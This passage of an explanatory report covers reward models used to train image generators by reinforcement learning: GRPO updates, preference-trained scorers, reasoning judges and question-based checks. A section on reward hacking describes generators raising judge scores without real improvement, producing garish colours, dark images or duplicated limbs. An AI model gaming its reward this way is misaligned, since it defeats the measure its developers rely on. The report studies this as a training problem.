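# Reward Models for Multimodal Generation: Overall Scores, Error Reports and Localised Feedback

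## How an image generator is trained against a judge

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a second model called the reward model, or judge, rates them, and the generator's weights are updated to make highly rated images more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Images can't be checked against a correct answer the way arithmetic can, so the judge's rating stands in for what people would think of the image, and the generator learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

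A judge can give the whole image one score, check it for particular errors, or mark where the errors are. Researchers disagree about which serves training best, and the disagreement is largely about how ratings are used to update the generator's weights. The usual starting point is a method from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that followed it within about a year, including some on video, image editing, speech and 3D models.

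### From noise to an image

Current image generators start from random noise and remove it gradually. Most of the models in this report are flow matching models, a family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. To pretrain one, developers take a real image $x_0$ (usually in a compressed form called a latent) and an array of random numbers $x_1$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

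Here $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the clean image to the noise.

Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise at $t = 1$. At each step, the network predicts the velocity and the sampler moves the array a small distance in the opposite direction, until $t$ reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model used in many of these experiments, normally takes 40 steps.

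*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) estimated the finished image at every generation step and measured how well each estimate matched the prompt. The match improved steeply at first, then began to level off about 11% of the way through the process for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. The main layout was already visible by then, and later steps mostly refine detail. A missing object and a badly drawn finger therefore probably originate at different points in the same run.

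### Why the steps need added noise

A flow matching model is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. Reinforcement learning needs randomness in this process to generate alternatives it can compare. Its update rule also uses the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation to calculate when the steps contain no randomness.

Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct for it, so that at each value of $t$ the images keep the same overall distribution as before. For a step of size $h$ towards the clean image, their rule amounts to

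$$x_{t-h} = x_t - \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]h + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z$$

where $v_\theta$ is the velocity that the network predicts with its current weights $\theta$, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of that noise. The term in round brackets looks obscure, but it works out as the network's own estimate of the original noise $x_1$. The rule removes a little more of the old noise to make room for the new. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, the designer sets its width, and the probability of any step follows from a standard formula.

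The width is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a$ chosen by hand. When Liu and colleagues tested different values of $a$, 0.1 gave too little variety and slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, and much larger values degraded the images until the reward fell to zero. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Ten-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but these flaws matter less in training because the method only compares images made by the same shortened process.

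### One round of training

The second half of the name, GRPO, stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that came from work on language models. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, here the generator.) A round starts with one prompt $c$, for which the generator makes a group of $G$ images. Flow-GRPO uses $G = 24$. The judge then gives each finished image $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the rewards become advantages:

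$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is positive for an image that scored above its group's average and negative for one that scored below it. Some older methods train an extra network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the extra network would need.

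Next comes the update. For every step $t$ of every image, the training program compares how probable that step is under the new weights and under the weights that made the image:

$$r_t^i(\theta) = \frac{P_t^i(\theta)}{P_t^i(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

$P_t^i(\theta)$ is short for $p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)$, the probability that the weights $\theta$ give to the step from one state of image $i$ to the next, slightly cleaner one, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights before the update. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the step becomes more likely. Training then looks for weights that maximise

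$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(r_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

averaged over many prompts. $T$ is the number of steps, 10 in this case. The product $r_t^i A_i$ grows when good images become more likely and bad ones less so. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so once a good image has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further, and the same holds in reverse for a bad image. The range can be very narrow. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on a judge that reasons before it scores, sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 when training the generator BAGEL.

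The last term penalises the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, for drifting from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart their predictions are. Both models draw each step from a bell curve of the same width, so the divergence reduces to the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance of the added noise. The weight $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues use 0.04 when the judge checks objects or lettering, and 0.01 when the judge is PickScore, a scorer trained on people's choices between images. The BAGEL run in *Think Before You Score* sets $\beta$ to zero.

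Liu, He and Li describe several later methods that do without the added noise. One of them, AWM, multiplies the pretraining loss by each image's advantage, which made training about 24 times faster than with Flow-GRPO. These methods still depend on ratings of finished images, so the choice of feedback matters for them too.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "a woman in a red hat waving from a bridge" and the group has four images instead of 24. The judge scores them 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.80. The mean is 0.80, so the differences from it are 0.02, 0, −0.02 and 0. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.0141, gives advantages of +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. (This standard deviation divides the sum of squares by $G$, as Yu and Lu do. With $G-1$, the nonzero advantages would be ±1.22.) The update makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and those that led to the third less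 likely. The steps that led to the other two contribute only to the drift penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.92, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.80 are six times as far apart, yet they produce exactly the same advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". When a judge gives nearly identical scores to similar images, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns what may be noise in the judge into a full-sized update to the weights.

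An advantage also only shows how an image ranks within its group. The third image may be a good picture that scored low only because the other images in the group were slightly better. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this happening on easy prompts, where most of the group scores high and some good images get negative advantages.

Hard prompts have the opposite problem. If the judge gives credit only for complete success and no image succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing about the task from that group. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, give the probability of this as $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the generator's success rate on the prompt and $G$ is the number of images in the group. At a 5% success rate with 24 images per group, about 29% of groups have no successes.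 The generator also can't respond by searching more widely, because the spread of the noise is fixed.

Zhang and Liu used the published Flow-GRPO model to test whether this kind of training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. They found this mostly true of drawing single objects, pairs of objects, correct counts and correct colours, where one image from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. On spatial relations, however, the trained model placed objects as asked in 94% of its images, compared with 16% for the original. It also succeeded 93% of the time on 31 spatial prompts where the original had failed in all 32 attempts at each. They attribute this to the model using the same weights for every prompt, so that success on some relations can repair a fault common to many.

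Suppose the first image, the best of the four, shows the woman waving a hand with six fingers. Its advantage of +1.41 applies to every step, although each step contributed something different (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *DenseGRPO*), and to every position in the picture (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing What Matters*). So the update encourages the six-fingered hand as strongly as the well-drawn bridge behind it.

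Training can still correct malformed hands, but only if the judge tends to score images with them a little lower than images without them. Over thousands of groups, the malformed hands should then be penalised more than they are rewarded, though this takes many images. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term credit assignment for the general problem of deciding which parts or steps of an output were responsible for its reward.

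### Three kinds of feedback

The image's second fault is that the woman's hat is blue, when the prompt specified red. The six-fingered hand is an artifact, a visual flaw regardless of the prompt. The blue hat is a prompt mismatch (many papers say "misalignment"), which is a fault only because it differs from the prompt. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a floating lamp as an example of an artifact, and a man standing still when the prompt has him jumping into a river as an example of a mismatch.

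Artifacts and prompt mismatches remain common in newer models. For *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had annotators inspect about 30,000 images from four recent generators. About a quarter of the images had no defect, 35.5% had only artifacts, 16.3% had only prompt mismatches, and 23.1% had both.

A judge could describe her picture in any of these ways:

| Kind of feedback | What the judge returns |
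|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.82 |
| Error report | The hand has six fingers; the hat is blue, not red |
| Localised feedback | A box around the hand and another around the hat, or a heatmap that is bright over both |

An overall score is one number for the whole output. An error-based reward comes from errors the judge checks for or counts, whether or not it also locates them. Localised feedback shows where in the output a judgement applies.

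Annotators can give several kinds of feedback on the same image. Liang and colleagues had annotators score each image for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The annotators also marked points on the flawed areas and selected the words in the prompt that the image did not match. Liang and colleagues turned each point into a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, then averaged the discs of three annotators to make a heatmap. Zhang and colleagues instead record each defect separately, as a box with a type, a written reason and an importance from 1 to 100.

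### What the judge examines and what reaches training

These kinds of feedback differ in what the judge checks in the image and in what information it passes to the update. A single scale from crude to detailed would conflate the two.

A judge can check for specific errors and still return only one number. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) present ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability it assigns to "no" as the reward. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) checks a set of separate facts about each image, but the update still receives a single number. Either method could mark down the picture of the woman on the bridge because of her hand, but the resulting advantage would also apply to the bridge and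 the sky.

Conversely, some methods vary the training update across the image without detecting any errors. Ni and colleagues start from an ordinary overall score and spread its advantage unevenly over the image, giving more weight to regions that a pretrained vision network identifies as visually important. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) also starts from one overall reward, and calculates how sensitive that reward is to each part of the image.

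Some systems are harder to classify. ImageDoctor is a judge that predicts heatmaps of flaws, but Zhang and colleagues found that its public training code computes a single advantage for each image and uses the heatmap only to reduce the weight of flagged areas. A flagged six-fingered hand would therefore be reinforced less than unflagged areas if the picture as a whole did well, but it would also be penalised less if the picture did badly, which is surely not what one wants. Zhang and colleagues' own method calculates a separate advantage for each location.

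Yu and Lu argue that the choice of judge matters, but so does whether the generator's update preserves the judge's detailed findings. So when a method with a more detailed judge beats one with an overall score, the gain may come from better error detection, better placement of the training signal, or both. Separating these effects requires a comparison that changes only one of them at a time.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

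A further choice is whether the judge rates images singly or against each other. The worked example used pointwise judging, in which each image gets its own score. In pairwise judging the judge receives two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues turn such choices into a reward by comparing every image with all the others in its group and taking its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x^i \succ x^j)$$

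The symbol $\mathbb{1}(x^i \succ x^j)$ equals 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. The win rates then replace the rewards in the advantage formula.

They argue that when two pictures are close in quality, saying which is better is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score. In the bridge example, suppose the first image beats all the others, the third loses to all, and the second beats the fourth. The win rates are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0.33, and the advantages come to about +1.34, +0.45, −1.34 and −0.45. The largest advantages are nearly as big as before, so if pairwise judging helps, the benefit has to come from a more reliable ranking rather than smaller updates. However, a pairwise verdict still applies to the whole image, so the six-fingered hand is rewarded or penalised along with everything else in it.

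### Reward hacking

Every judge misses some flaws, and training against it tends to produce images that have them. Reward hacking means raising the judge's reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Hong and colleagues observed it in Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise. Training on a human-preference scorer led to garish, over-saturated colours, while training on an object detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Under every reward they tried, the images had structural flaws such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Wang and colleagues saw another judge's scores rise steadily while the images became unnaturally dark.

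The drift penalty is the standard defence. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When the judge was PickScore, removing the penalty did not harm quality, but the pictures converged on one style and different starting noise gave almost the same image. With the penalty, training took longer to reach the same reward.

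The penalty has another drawback, which Zhang and Liu illustrate with the prompt "a purple bear". The original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as "teddy bear", a different category, and marks wrong. With the penalty, the trained model keeps drawing toys and failing. Without it, the model learns to draw a bear that the detector recognises as one, but always in the same pale style.

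## The case for one overall score

Most reward models in use return a single score for the whole image, and their developers give several reasons for this. People can quickly choose the better of two images without listing defects or drawing boxes, and one public dataset holds more than a million such choices. A model trained on these choices can then score an image without comparing it to another. A single score also works with any reinforcement learning method, since they all need a reward for each output.

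Another argument is that the qualities that make an image good interact. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names five that matter in a poster: basic visual quality, freedom from AI artifacts, correct lettering, fidelity to the prompt and aesthetic value. It argues that their combined effect on people's preferences "cannot be reduced to a simple weighted average". Crowded lettering might ruin a perfume advertisement but suit a poster for a punk concert, and it would be hard to write an error list in advance that distinguishes the two cases. Lai and colleagues therefore want a judge that considers all these qualities together and returns one balanced verdict.

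Scoring images individually also requires fewer judgements. A group of $G$ images needs $G$ evaluations, whereas comparing every pair needs $G(G-1)/2$. For the usual group of 24, that means 24 evaluations instead of 276. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which image comes first. *Think Before You Score* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs of edited images when the order was reversed. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 25.5%.

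### Learning a score from choices

Annotators only say which of two images they prefer, so training needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Most scorers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, write the probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ for the prompt $c$ as

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \text{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

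where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the judge's scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wider gap moves it towards 1 or 0. If $r_w$ is the score of the image people chose and $r_l$ the score of the other, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\, \text{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the judge scores two pictures of the woman on the bridge, one with a normal hand and one with six fingers. Early in training it gives the first 0.4 and the second 1.2, but people preferred the first. The formula gives that preference a probability of only 0.31, so the loss is 1.17. The update raises the first score and lowers the second, each with a strength of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Later in training the scores might be 1.5 and 0.7, which makes the probability 0.69, the loss 0.37 and the strength 0.31. When the first score is 3 points higher than the second, the strength falls to 0.05, but it never reaches zero.

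The preference label does not identify the malformed finger as the fault, so from this pair alone the reward model could equally learn to penalise something in the second picture's sky. Over many thousands of pairs, however, malformed hands should appear more often in the losing image, while most features of the sky should not. An overall score can therefore come to reflect a local fault, provided that the fault affects people's choices often enough.

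The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, so the scores have no natural zero, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which compares only images made for the same prompt.

### The first scorers

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all date from 2023. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, a pair of networks that convert an image and a text into two lists of numbers. The more closely the lists point in the same direction, the better the image matches the text. Fine-tuning on people's choices shifts this measure from matching towards preference. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which also relates images to text. Ma and colleagues count 137,000 training comparisons for ImageReward, 584,000 for PickScore and 798,000 for HPSv2. PickScore's comparisons came from users choosing between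 images, while annotators supplied those for the other two.

These scorers are biased towards particular visual qualities. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested nine scorers on inpainting, which means filling in a masked part of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt and paired the images that each scorer rated highest and lowest. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on such pairs without needing a scorer during training. HPSv2 tended to favour bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore tended to favour the opposite.

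The generator determined which bias did less harm. BrushNet already makes vibrant images, and training it on PickScore's selections raised GPT-4's rating of its output from 79.4 to 82.7, while training it on HPSv2's raised the rating only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and its rating rose more with HPSv2's selections, from 83.9 to 84.7, than with PickScore's, which raised it to 84.2. Choosing pairs by their average rank from all nine judges came close to the better result both times, at 82.2 and 84.6. Even crude overall scores can therefore be useful, and combining several offsets some of their biases.

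### Scores from vision-language models

Later scorers replaced CLIP with vision-language models, which process the image and the prompt together. Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 passes features from Qwen2-VL through a small added network, called a regression head, which outputs the score.

The head in fact produces two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, so each score is a bell curve instead of a point. The predicted probability of a choice is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, averaged over both curves. If the means are 0.8 apart, as in the example above, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls from 0.69 to about 0.64. The judge can therefore make a less confident prediction about a difficult pair by widening the curves instead of moving the means together, and a mistaken label does less damage.

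Ma and colleagues also collected better data. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images, including high-quality photographs that give the reward model examples from the top of the quality range. Annotators first had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly. Between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair, except for images from Midjourney, where the users' own selections served as labels. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the data behind HPSv2.

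SpatialScore, the reward model in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, also models its score as a bell curve. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a special marker at the end of the input. The model's internal representation of that marker draws on both image and text, and the head converts this representation into the curve's mean and standard deviation.

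Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, object to regression heads altogether. Vision-language models learn by predicting the next word, they argue, and a new layer that outputs a number makes poor use of that ability. Their judge instead answers a question, namely whether a new image $x_2$ is better than a reference image $x_1$, and the reward is the probability it gives to the word "yes":

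$$r = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, c, i)$$

Here $i$ stands for instructions that list the criteria. If the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 80%, the reward is 0.8. The generator makes several candidates, and the one that does best in pairwise comparisons becomes the reference for later training. The judge also learns to explain its answer, but it gives the answer first, so the probability is available during generator training without the explanation. A variant scores single images by asking the judge whether each one meets a quality standard.

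Wu and colleagues trained judges with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found that larger ones led to better images. When they compared the two designs at 2 billion parameters, rewards from the "yes" judge still varied more late in training than those from the regression judge. They take this as evidence that the "yes" judge resists reward hacking, since a generator that exploits its judge tends to produce uniform, high-scoring images. This evidence is indirect, because a noisy judge would also produce varied rewards.

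Lai and colleagues instead prefer a regression head for scoring single images. They argue that scores read from answer words depend on categories that people define, which may not suit the real range of images. Starting from the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they built a simple regression judge and a "yes" judge that compares pairs. On their harder poster test, the regression judge agreed with people 85.0% of the time and the "yes" judge 83.8%. The two were trained differently, so this doesn't settle which method is better, but it gives no sign that a regression head makes a judge much less accurate.

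### EditScore

Some recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for image editing, where the generator receives a picture and an instruction to change it. The judge assesses whether the edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else alone, and separately whether the picture looks natural and is free of artifacts. For each assessment, it writes its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 25.

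The final score is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{S_{SC}\cdot S_{PQ}}$, where $S_{SC}$ is the score for the edit and $S_{PQ}$ is the score for visual quality. An edit that scores 4 for following the instruction and 25 for quality gets 10, while an ordinary average would give 14.5. High visual quality therefore compensates less for a failed edit. The written reasoning varies between runs, so Luo and colleagues often run the judge four times and average the scores.

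They trained it on about 70,000 samples, with scores and reasons from GPT-4.1. They left out tasks that no editor did well and cases where all the results scored about the same. To test it, they had experts rank the output of 11 editing models, which gave 3,072 preference pairs. The experts worked in pairs and discussed each case. In a trial, experts working alone agreed completely in 90% of cases on whether an edit followed the instruction, but in only 79% on overall quality. Discussion raised these figures to 93% and 90%. Overall preferences may be easy to collect, but people also disagree about them most.

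The version with 7 billion parameters matched the experts' choice for overall quality in 65.9% of pairs, or 72.7% when four runs were averaged. The 72-billion version scored 70.3%, or 76.3% with averaging, and GPT-5 scored 75.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smaller version's starting model, scored 43.2%. Ties count as errors on this test, so a score below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Without the written reasoning, the smaller version's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.1%.

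Luo and colleagues then trained the editor OmniGen2 using the average of four runs of the 7-billion-parameter judge. OmniGen2's score on GEdit-Bench, an editing test, rose from 6.28 to 6.68. It reached only 6.42 when the judge was untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 6.73 when the judge was GPT-4.1. Another editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, improved from 6.15 to 6.87. When the researchers replaced Flow-GRPO with TempFlow-GRPO, which weights the generation steps differently, OmniGen2 reached 7.21 with the same judge. This supports the claim that an overall score works with different training methods.

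A judge's usefulness in training depends on more than its agreement with people. Luo and colleagues trained two judges on the same images, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and one with labels from GPT-5. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the first judge's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. Training with the first judge also produced a slightly better editor, which scored 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 graded the results and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did. Stretching the scale alone would make no difference to GRPO, so the wider spread presumably helps by separating images that the other judge scores alike.

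### "Think Before You Score"

The Thinking Reward Model (TRM) in *Think Before You Score* writes a new rubric, or list of criteria, for each image it judges. For a generated picture, the rubric typically has 8 to 14 criteria. Most concern the prompt, with two or three each for aesthetics and technical quality. TRM marks each criterion 1 or 0, giving 0 when unsure. It then summarises the results for each of these three categories and gives a final score from 0 to 10.

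Under its instructions, the judge should base the final score mainly on the list, allow for important problems the list missed, and give a 0 if the main subject is absent. For the woman on the bridge, the judge might mark "the hat is red" and "hands have normal anatomy" as failed, then decide how much each failure should count instead of simply tallying them. The generator receives only the final score.

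TRM starts from Qwen3.5-9B and learns from about 20,000 generation cases and 28,000 editing cases. Another model drafted the rubrics, and experts reviewed them for gaps and repetition. That model then used the rubrics to mark and score the images, and experts adjusted the results. The training set includes examples chosen for flaws in hands, faces and bodies.

A second stage uses about 4,000 preference pairs. The developers first tried a reward in the style of Bradley–Terry, but the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale because that reward keeps rising as the gap widens, even when the pair is already in the right order. Their replacement has the judge assess each image eight times and compares each score with the other image's average. An assessment earns 1 if it puts the images in the right order by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. For generated images the margin is 0.05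 on normalised scores, so a gap of 0.08 earns as much as a gap of 0.5, and the judge can learn the order without exaggerating the difference.

On two tests of preferences between generated images, GenAI-Bench and Multimodal RewardBench 2, TRM agreed with people in 71.2% and 67.9% of pairs. Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.9% and 59.4% under the same procedure. These figures leave out ties, which made up 12.2% and 20.7% of TRM's verdicts. Counting each tie as half right lowers TRM's accuracy to 68.4% and 63.9%. HPSv3, an older model that gives a score without writing any text, reached 70.8% and 60.2%, and its finely graded scores should rarely tie. With ties counted, HPSv3 is therefore probably slightly ahead of TRM on the first test and behind it on the second.

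The editing results need a similar adjustment. On Luo and colleagues' preference pairs, TRM reached 77.3% for overall quality, compared with 70.3% for a single run of EditScore's 72-billion-parameter version. Averaging four runs raises EditScore's result to 76.3%, which reduces TRM's lead to about one point, though TRM has an eighth as many parameters.

TRM then served as the reward for three image generators:

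| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.1 → 86.6 | 74.9 → 80.7 | 75.6 → 81.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.8 → 85.3 | 70.8 → 77.6 | 74.8 → 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.2 → 86.2 | 72.9 → 78.0 | 72.8 → 76.2 |

All four tests mainly measure how well an image follows its prompt, so the gains are weak evidence about artifacts. On BAGEL, the developers also compared TRM with AlphaGRPO, whose reward breaks the request into parts that a model can verify separately. TRM scored 81.4 on TIIF-Bench's long prompts and AlphaGRPO scored 78.1. The two rewards also differ in other ways, but the result shows that an overall score can compete with one assembled from separate checks.

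Training the editor SenseNova-U1.5 with TRM raised its ImgEdit score from 4.30 to 4.52, and training it with the 72-billion-parameter EditScore raised it to 4.51. After 300 training steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore, so TRM was still giving different scores to images that EditScore had begun to score alike.

### One number for different faults

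The main objection to a single score is that it merges different faults. A picture of the woman with the correct red hat but a six-fingered hand might score 0.80, and so might one with the wrong blue hat and a normal hand. Equal rewards give equal advantages, so training can't favour either the correct hat or the correct hand.

Luo and colleagues report two mistakes that EditScore made despite writing out its reasoning. In the first, the instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but left the cat with severe orange artifacts, and EditScore gave the result 22 out of 25. In the second, the instruction was to make a man handsome. The editor subtly smoothed his skin, but EditScore detected no difference and gave 0 for following the instruction.

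Defenders of overall scores can reply that these are failures of training. A judge that reliably gives lower scores to pictures with a sixth finger doesn't also need to report the finger.

SpatialScore offers the best evidence for this reply because it outputs only a score. To train it, its developers had GPT-5 write prompts with complex spatial relations and then alter one or more of them, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same generator drew an image from each prompt, and people checked that the first image matched the original prompt. The two images in each of the 80,000 pairs should therefore differ mainly in the spatial error, so SpatialScore has little else to learn from.

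On 365 new pairs made in much the same way, SpatialScore chose the correct image 95.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 89.0% for GPT-5. The table also gives Lai and colleagues' results for general preferences and for posters from recent generators. All figures are percentages of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | General preferences | Recent posters | Spatial relations |
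|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 49.3 | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 44.1 | 50.9 |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 for spatial relations) | 65.3 | 43.7 | 46.3 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 41.2 | 65.2 |
| PosterReward-Lite | 77.1 | 85.0 | – |
| PosterReward | 77.8 | 86.0 | – |
| SpatialScore | – | – | 95.8 |

HPSv3 is by far the best of the four general scorers at predicting general preferences, but it does worse than guessing on the posters. PosterReward-Lite, which also returns only a number, gets 85.0% of them right. It was trained on poster preferences from a set of 70,000, using those on which several AI models agreed. The full PosterReward first writes an analysis of the five qualities and passes it to the scoring model, but this improves accuracy by just one point. In EditScore, written reasoning added about four points. On this evidence, suitable training pairs matter far more than a written account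 of the faults.

The generator also benefits. Training FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore raised its score on DPG-Bench's spatial questions from 0.871 to 0.932, and its overall score from 82.9 to 85.0. A version trained with GenEval's object detector fell to 57.0 overall. But GenEval's prompts are short and follow a template, so the narrow prompts may have contributed as much to the drop as the detector did.

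This evidence doesn't show that an overall score reflects every local fault. An object on the wrong side of a picture is a much larger error than an extra finger. SpatialScore also needed 80,000 pairs built around one known type of mistake, so its developers had to decide in advance which errors the score should reflect. TRM trained on malformed hands, but its accuracy figures cover whole benchmarks and don't separate out such cases. It also writes down its checks before it scores, so it is weaker evidence that a model can account for faults without reporting them.

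## The case for separate checks and rubrics

Other researchers want the judge to answer specific questions. Anyone can check whether a picture shows three cows, but not whether it deserves a score of 0.82 or 0.80. The answers also show why one image scored above another. Some lists of questions come straight from the prompt, while rubrics can also include anything else people care about, such as sharp detail or normal hands.

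### Turning a prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to write and answer such questions automatically. If a prompt asks for five striped monkeys in front of three pink cows, which are to the left of four clocks, a language model (originally GPT-3) splits it into elements such as "five", "striped" and "monkeys". For each element, it writes one question whose right answer is yes ("Are there five monkeys?") and one multiple-choice question whose right answer is the element itself ("How many monkeys are there?"). A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and *TIFA* drops any question on which the two models disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only seven unreasonable.

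A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image. If $a_i$ is the right answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer, the score is the share of the $N$ questions it gets right:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, which relies on CLIP alone. A later test, DSG, limited each question to a single fact and removed overlaps between questions. *DreamSync* (2023) used feedback of this kind to train a generator. The paper used BLIP-2 as the question-answering model in training and PaLI for part of the evaluation, in case the generator had only learned to suit BLIP-2.

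Later tests were less favourable. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) tested whether such metrics correctly rank images by number of errors. TIFA and DSG did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors that generators had made naturally. Splitting a prompt into questions only helps if the judge can answer them.

### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

The original GenEval uses an object detector to check whether images match their prompts, but the detector agrees less with people on newer image generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people accepted 93.1% of the images Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made for the original GenEval prompts, while the detector accepted only 75.4%. The gap was about three points or less for the two oldest generators tested.

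Their replacement has 800 prompts, each containing 3 to 10 prompt facts, or separately checkable statements (they call these "atoms"). The monkey prompt comes from this test and has ten facts: three kinds of object, a count for each, two attributes (striped and pink) and two spatial relations. Templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so every fact gets a question. TIFA's language model could not guarantee this for long prompts.

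The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, replaces right and wrong with the probability $p_i$ that the judge gives to the correct answer. For a count, this adds up the probabilities of answers such as "5" and "five". There are two ways to combine the results:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

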